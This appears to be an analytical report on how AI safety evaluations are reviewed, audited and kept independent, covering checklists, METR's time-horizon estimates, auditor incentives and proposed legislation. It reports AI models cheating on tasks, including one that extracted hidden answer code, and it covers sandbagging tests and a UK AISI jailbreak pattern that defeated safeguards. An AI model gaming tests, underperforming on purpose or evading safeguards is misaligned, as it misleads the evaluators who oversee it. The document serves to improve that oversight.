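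Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a checklist when reviewers actually use it. Their simulated reviewers were language models that each attended to only one area of concern, as busy people tend to. The table shows the average squared error for NeurIPS papers, measured against the average score from nearly 50 such reviewers.

| | One reviewer | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 0.82 | 0.21 |
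| Official NeurIPS 2021 checklist | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 questions learned from past reviews | 0.21 | 0.10 |

With about ten reviewers, the group without a checklist did as well as the group with the learned checklist. A shared checklist draws everyone's attention to the same questions, and adding reviewers doesn't reduce this bias.

Liu and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank two sets of three papers, one set with a checklist that a language model had filled in. People put 48% of the pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, about the same as guessing, and 22% with it.

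These results favour checklists, but "wrong" here means different from what reviewers in general thought, or from how NeurIPS reviewers had ranked the papers. If most reviewers never ask about a judge's error rates, a list learned from their reviews is unlikely to include that question. Liu and colleagues also restricted their list to questions that the paper and its supplement can answer, so it can't catch errors that only new labels would reveal.

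A rule is harder to satisfy by just ticking a box if it requires a number, a quotation or a file that someone else can check. The simulated reviewers had to support each criticism with a quotation. Bean and colleagues similarly suggest that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skipped. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for a STREAM criterion only if the report contained specified details. In most cases two of them scored each test independently, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

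### Reviewers' time

Reviewers are mostly unpaid, and many review only because they have submitted papers themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even a diligent reviewer has only a few weeks, and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer. The known incentives to review well are weak. The best reviewers get free conference registration, and organisers may, but rarely do, reject the papers of authors who review badly.

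Rules can require authors to do most of the work, leaving reviewers with a spot check. Suppose a paper claims that its judge has a precision of 90%, and the authors submit the flagged answers with their own labels. A reviewer labels 20 of the answers, chosen at random, which takes an hour at three minutes each. If the claim is true, about two of the 20 should be harmless. A reviewer who questions the claim when six or more are harmless will do so only about 1% of the time if the true precision is 90%, but 98% of the time if it is 50%.

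This check catches only large errors in precision, but those are the errors that have reversed rankings in published work. A conference could arrange an hour's check for a random sample of papers even if it can't check them all.

### Accepting a paper before its results

A team that validates its judge may lose its headline result, and no reporting rule removes that risk. With a registered report, the team can still publish, because the journal approves the study plan in advance and agrees to publish whatever the study finds. For a jailbreak study, the plan would name the prompts, target models, number of tries per request, judge and size of the human-labelled sample. Reviewers could then ask for 500 labels without putting publication at risk.

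The evidence on registered reports comes from other sciences, where they contain far more negative results than ordinary papers. This suggests that the format reduces pressure to find a positive result, but researchers may also choose it for their riskier ideas. More negative results also don't prove that the measurements are more accurate. A registered plan that uses an unvalidated judge would still produce an unvalidated number, and the journal would be committed to publishing it.

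In AI safety, a target model may also be out of date before reviewers approve the plan. Researchers could avoid this problem by registering a method and a rule for choosing models, such as the newest public model from each of four companies on the day testing starts. Even without a journal, companies can record in advance what result would overturn their conclusions, and one STREAM criterion covers whether they did.

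### Correcting published papers

Many errors become apparent only after publication, when other people try to use the work. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the large machine learning conferences have no good way to correct the record. They generally can't attach a correction to a flawed paper, have no editorial board that can remove it, and leave withdrawal to the authors. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them.

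Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences, with its own peer review. They describe several cases where it might have helped. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper on training private models from condensed data, and other researchers then showed that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. Another researcher found that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a paper about it. One critique appeared in a respected journal but has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

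Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. Their examples show that serious errors get through review, but not how often, or whether a new track for critiques would reduce the harm. The track might also reward people for making flaws look worse than they are. To guard against this, they would have the original authors help review each critique, and they suggest running a pilot first.

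Main conferences already publish some critiques, such as the ICML paper that compared judges to a coin flip. A special track would matter more for useful but less dramatic findings, such as a popular judge failing on one new family of models. An error like two swapped rows in a table needs only a short correction attached to the paper, which a conference could offer with little effort.

### Letting AI do the checking

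AI tools could take over some of the work that reviewers have no time for. BenchGuard, which uses leading language models to audit benchmarks, found that many apparent failures by AI agents were faults in the test. In some tasks the instructions pointed to the wrong file, and in others the grader rejected valid answers. AI Evaluation Digest reports that BenchGuard caught defects that expert reviewers had missed, for under $15 a run, which is less than about eight human labels would cost at the price Souly and colleagues paid.

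The low price is a strong argument for running such a tool on every new benchmark, as long as someone confirms its findings. Human reviewers are still useful, since engineers found more broken tasks than the automated review did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. AI is also less dependable at building tests than at checking them. In another study in the digest, leading coding models tried to automate the evaluation of AI agents, and their code ran successfully only 30% of the time.

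Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model would find the same problems in papers as human reviewers. Given each paper and the 100-question checklist, the model found 30 of the 32 points that reviewers had raised about 16 papers. With a checklist of 6,000 very specific questions, it found only seven, so the result depends heavily on how the checklist is written. The test doesn't show how many of the model's other criticisms were sound.

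*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can agree with one another considerably more often than the NeurIPS committees did. This agreement is of little use if the models share a blind spot, because a consistent AI committee could overlook an unvalidated judge in every paper, where a human committee might miss it only by chance. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that authors can game AI reviewers and that these reviewers sometimes invent problems. Other research they cite finds that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, which may be an advantage when checking measurements.

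The ICLR conference tested AI feedback on reviewers' drafts in 2025, and in 2026 EMNLP (a language-processing conference) and NeurIPS began experiments with AI reviews and assistants. The most promising use of AI is also the narrowest, which is recomputing every printed result from its formula. A program that did this would have caught the swapped rows in Yu and colleagues' table, and they could have confirmed the error in a minute.

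### Who can afford strict rules

Strict rules could favour rich groups, which can pay for labels and staff. Yu and colleagues raise this worry about their own recommendations and rate each item on their checklist as low, medium or high effort. Margins of error are low effort. Measuring agreement between raters, or testing whether scores change when someone rewords the prompts, is medium. Tracking how often each kind of request occurs in real use, or involving the people a harm affects, is high. When a full assessment is not feasible, they suggest rough estimates and a clear statement of what the test does not cover.

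Very small teams can run the cheaper checks. Gao had no outside funding, ran everything on one free graphics card, reused human labels that others had published and relied on a volunteer for part of the new labelling. The work still showed how much an attack success rate can depend on the judge. Conferences could lower the cost further by funding shared sets of labelled answers from new models, though each team would still have to check its judge on its own attack.

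Loose rules also favour established groups. *Publishing Without Journals* describes an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured papers by famous authors and prestigious institutions more than other reviewers did. When a paper contains no evidence about its measurements, a reviewer who knows the authors may rely on their reputation. A small team with 200 labelled answers has better evidence than reputation, but this helps the team only if reviewers look for it.

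The demands can also grow with the possible harm, as Salaudeen and colleagues propose. A company that cites a refusal rate as a reason to release a model to millions of people can afford to pay people to label several thousand answers, and it has far less excuse than a small team for omitting the human labels.

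## What outside audits can catch and what limits them

A peer reviewer works from what the authors submit. An outside auditor with the developer's cooperation can also use the unreleased model, read the logs of its tests and question the staff who ran them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' own industry body, says the benefits of outside assessment include confirming safety claims, applying independent methods and adding expertise. The benefits an audit provides depend on whether the auditor runs its own tests, repeats the developer's tests or inspects the developer's methods and records.

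### Testing, repeating and inspecting

Outsiders who run their own tests can find dangers that the developer missed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single attack pattern that produced forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests in the test. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern through long conversations. But OpenAI had supplied the requests, so the test could not show whether those requests covered the right dangers.

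An outside test that finds nothing alarming is harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

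Repeating the developer's test can reveal unstable results and errors in the developer's description of the set-up. Inspecting the records can reveal choices that a rerun would miss, such as a threshold that the team set after it saw the score. In the earlier example, a hacking test lost three would-be successes to crashes. An auditor who repeats that test on the same software may lose the long attempts again and get a similarly low score. A different test may give a higher figure, but the auditor won't know why without checking the logs, which record the three crashes.

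Stored records also give an auditor the easiest way to check a judge. Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 harmful requests and the judge flags 500 of the answers. An auditor picks 300 of the other 9,500 at random and reads them, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If none is harmful, the judge has probably missed harm in fewer than 1% of the unflagged answers. If 12 are harmful, the judge has missed about 380 harmful answers. Assuming the 500 flags are correct, the model's failure rate is then about 9%, compared with 5% based on the flags alone. The auditor needs only the stored answers and the right to choose which ones to read, not access to the model.

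Outsiders often get summaries instead of records. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. If a faulty judge had produced one of the 212 scores, METR would have had little chance of noticing. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it has not meant to claim that it audited anything.

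### Successes that were not successes

METR is best known for estimating time horizons. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times. It runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. It then uses language models, keyword searches and people to look for runs in which the model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Several human reviewers check the suspicious runs and settle the final scores.

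OpenAI reports that these checks cut GPT-5.4's estimated horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6. The lower estimate excludes successes that human reviewers found the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. METR published its result in April 2026.

A small amount of cheating can change a time horizon this much. In an invented example, a model passes 65% of four-hour tasks, 55% of eight-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, so its success rate crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If reviewers then disqualify ten passes in every hundred attempts at each length for cheating, the rates become 55%, 45% and 35%, and the crossing point drops to just under six hours.

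The correction was to METR's own first estimate, not to a number OpenAI had published, so it is evidence that apparent successes should be checked by hand, but not that outsiders are more accurate. It also made the model look less capable, so an evaluator that wanted to raise the alarm would have had little reason to check so carefully.

Human review can identify cheating, but someone still has to decide how to count it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

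| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving those runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

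### Rules written by interested parties

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, sets out what the company thinks an outside evaluation must report to be valid. Evaluators should first state which claim they are testing. To show the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness and a generous budget. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should attack them as skillfully as the adversary they have in mind could.

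The token budget can greatly change a test's result. In a UK AISI hacking test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI wants evaluators to call such a score a lower bound.

Evaluators should also report how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it, in effect, that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Reporting only the correct answers would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

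OpenAI is one of the companies under evaluation, and it asks capability testers to include at least a baseline run of its models through its own product, Codex. A long list of validity problems also gives any developer more grounds for disputing a result it dislikes. But stronger elicitation usually makes a model look more dangerous, so the central recommendation runs against the company's short-term interest. The bigger weakness is that the list omits the precision and recall of automatic judges and the question of who decides what evaluators may publish.

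Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, deal with the second omission and much else. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. Their four AI Assurance Levels tell readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusion:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
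| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

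A judge with poor recall could go unnoticed in an AAL-1 audit if the auditor accepted the company's grading. But Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to choose their own metrics and should protect construct validity, and an auditor who took construct validity seriously would check the judge too. They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new version of a model can make an audit out of date within days.

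Many of the people behind this proposal would benefit from it. Some work for METR, Apollo Research or the testing company UL Solutions, which could all expect more work if audits became standard. Others work for an insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company. The contributors also include academics with less at stake, and not every contributor endorses every claim. The conflict of interest is hard to avoid because nobody else knows as much about how these assessments work, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside the field that audits improve anything.

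### What companies do with the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what happened after outsiders found a problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the team classified 211 as adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and on hazards that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible.

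Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the team found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is based only on public responses that credited the outsiders, so it probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company that quietly fixed a jailbreak, or announced a fix without crediting the outsiders, would count as not responding. Companies have good reasons to keep some fixes quiet, because describing a fix can help attackers get around it. Casper also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the Belfer study ends by recommending formal rules for access and follow-up, so he has a view on the matter.

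Repeating the original attack or test on the company's current model would show how many of the 154 problems remain, but not why the others are gone. Until someone does this, the study supports the narrower conclusion that the public usually can't tell whether an outside finding changed anything.

### Access by invitation

Outside groups can usually test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios.

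An auditor that refuses the companies' money still depends on them. Donors fund METR, and its work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid. But companies have given METR access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, and if a developer stops inviting METR, it can't evaluate that developer's next model early.

Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential information, and it reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text on Mythos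 5.1 before METR approved it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that both companies have sought significant control over publication because they worry about trade secrets.

That worry is legitimate, and an evaluator who leaked a training method would not be given access again. A contract could protect secrets without giving the developer a veto over publication. It could let the developer remove listed technical details within a fixed time, and let the evaluator publish its overall conclusion even if the developer objected.

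The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written minimum conditions for independence, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that they have large gaps. The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be considering an offer from the company it is assessing. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter disclosure and a waiting period between jobs would close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that a company can use future access to pressure evaluators, which would remain possible under any voluntary scheme.

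Critics suspect some evaluators of being too close to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. These critics suspect the evaluators of having already made up their minds about the danger. Neither suspicion shows that a given measurement is wrong, but publishing the scored answers would let both groups of critics check the measurements themselves.

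Evaluators also learn things from people inside the companies, and that route may have become riskier. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

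The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers passed on and what the rules said. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees now have a reason to be less frank when evaluators ask them questions.

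A more basic objection is that outside evaluation may do harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that it moves the burden of proof away from the companies. Experts disagree about nearly everything in the field and still warn of human extinction, so on this view developers should have to show that a model is safe. Once evaluators are responsible for looking for danger, finding none starts to look like permission. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the related concern that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. METR partly answers the first objection by warning readers of its own reports not to treat a lack of findings as permission, but the warnings work only if readers get as far as the independence note.

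### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditor independence matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial.

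The trial covered 473 plants, of which the researchers assigned 233 at random to the new system and left the rest with the old one. Under the new system:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no money to withhold.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
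- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its audits were. Auditors there tended to report readings just below the legal limit. According to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% actually did.

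Those auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 plants that were over the limit, which in the terms used for judges is a recall of at most 12%. A pass was nearly worthless as evidence that a plant was within the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those (56%) were over the limit, compared with 59% of all plants.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the trial introduced most of the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed.

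The trial shows that people with the right instruments and training will report false numbers on a large scale when the firm they are checking controls their income, and that changing the incentives can correct much of this. The 7% should not be read as an estimate of how honest AI evaluators are. Nobody has shown that they falsify results, and METR has published findings that its hosts are unlikely to have welcomed.

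Re-checks carry over to AI most easily. A second team can relabel a random sample of the answers a first team scored, and the stored answers don't change, whereas a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. This would work for refusal rates and attack success rates. It would work much less well for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, because there is no way to measure the true value.

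Central payment would help evaluators that charge developers, but it would not remove the main pressure on a group like METR, which depends on developers for access. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which could not lawfully turn the auditor away, a developer could drop an evaluator after a bad report. To prevent this, a central fund for AI would have to assign access as well as money.

Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors and few developers. If only two groups can run a given biology test, choosing between them by lot still stops the developer from picking the friendlier one, but each group will expect to work with the same few developers repeatedly, which gives it a reason to please them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so no single one mattered much to an auditor.

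The cut in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. The state regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limit, so an honest report had consequences. The regulator also approved the changes under study and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. An honest report about an AI model has consequences mainly if the developer chooses to act on it or a government can force the developer to act.

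### Flaws found from outside

Anyone with an account can test a released model with its real safeguards, which many system card tests leave out. Outsiders also think to try different things than the developer's staff do. An outsider's audit of randomly chosen tasks in SWE-Bench Pro found lenient tests months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Finding one flaw reveals little about how often it occurs. If a developer claims that its model answers at most 1% of harmful requests, one harmful answer does not refute the claim. A report is more useful if it also includes how many requests failed to get a harmful answer, which version of the model the researcher tested, and whether the attack works again. Harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests drawn from the developer's own categories would be strong evidence against the claim.

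The main obstacles to outside audits are legal and practical. Terms of use often forbid the kind of testing that reveals a flaw, so a researcher may lose their account or worse. Companies may have no obvious place to report a harmful answer, even if they have one for conventional software bugs. And a jailbreak reported to only one company may also work on four other companies' models.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes remedies borrowed from software security. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, companies would promise not to pursue those who test in good faith, and a shared centre would pass reports to every affected developer. A developer worried that this promise would shelter attackers who call themselves researchers could limit it to people who report promptly, avoid other users' data and keep dangerous details private.

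### Evaluators with legal powers

Three proposals before the US Congress would make access compulsory, but none had become law as of December 4, 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Three congressional proposals differ in how much power they would give evaluators. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

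An inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and can read logs that an invited evaluator would have to request. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may still adopt its views or hope for a job there. They could also face pressure from politicians who want a domestic company to win. Rotating the inspectors and re-checking a random sample of their work, as in Gujarat, would address some of these problems.

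Compulsory access would not validate any measurement either. A government evaluator who runs 10,000 requests through a judge with a recall of 17% will miss about 83% of the harmful cases, as would anyone else using that judge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

METR needs at least one to two weeks to produce a time-horizon estimate. The runs themselves should take only about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair and people must review suspicious successes. METR does not promise to cover every important model, and in spring 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. It also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Evaluating better models costs more because someone has to write longer tasks and pay experts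 to attempt them.

Evaluators also make mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in the statistics behind its time horizon estimates. Other people could have found the error because METR publishes its analysis code and data, but they could not find a similar one in an evaluation that rests on confidential records.

Secrecy limits who can check an evaluation, even within the organisation running it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer and makes it more willing to share, but a colleague who might have spotted a faulty judge may not know that the evaluation exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and giving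 the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. Adding a second reviewer with the same clearance would take little extra work.

The shortage of auditors makes the independence rules harder to apply. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at a company that makes one. Barring them from auditing for two years would make auditors more independent but also scarcer. Rapid hiring could fill the gap with people who can complete a checklist but wouldn't recognise a broken test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and note that costs rise with the level of assurance.

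Some audit work does not require scarce experts. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard statement of who carried out an audit, what access they had and how they protected its integrity. Writing one takes an afternoon. Trained labellers can check most judges, although those for chemistry and biology need specialists. Anyone who checks records as carefully as an accountant can confirm that a developer logged every run and fixed its threshold before seeing the score. Dividing the work this way would leave the experts free for elicitation and tests of dangerous capabilities.
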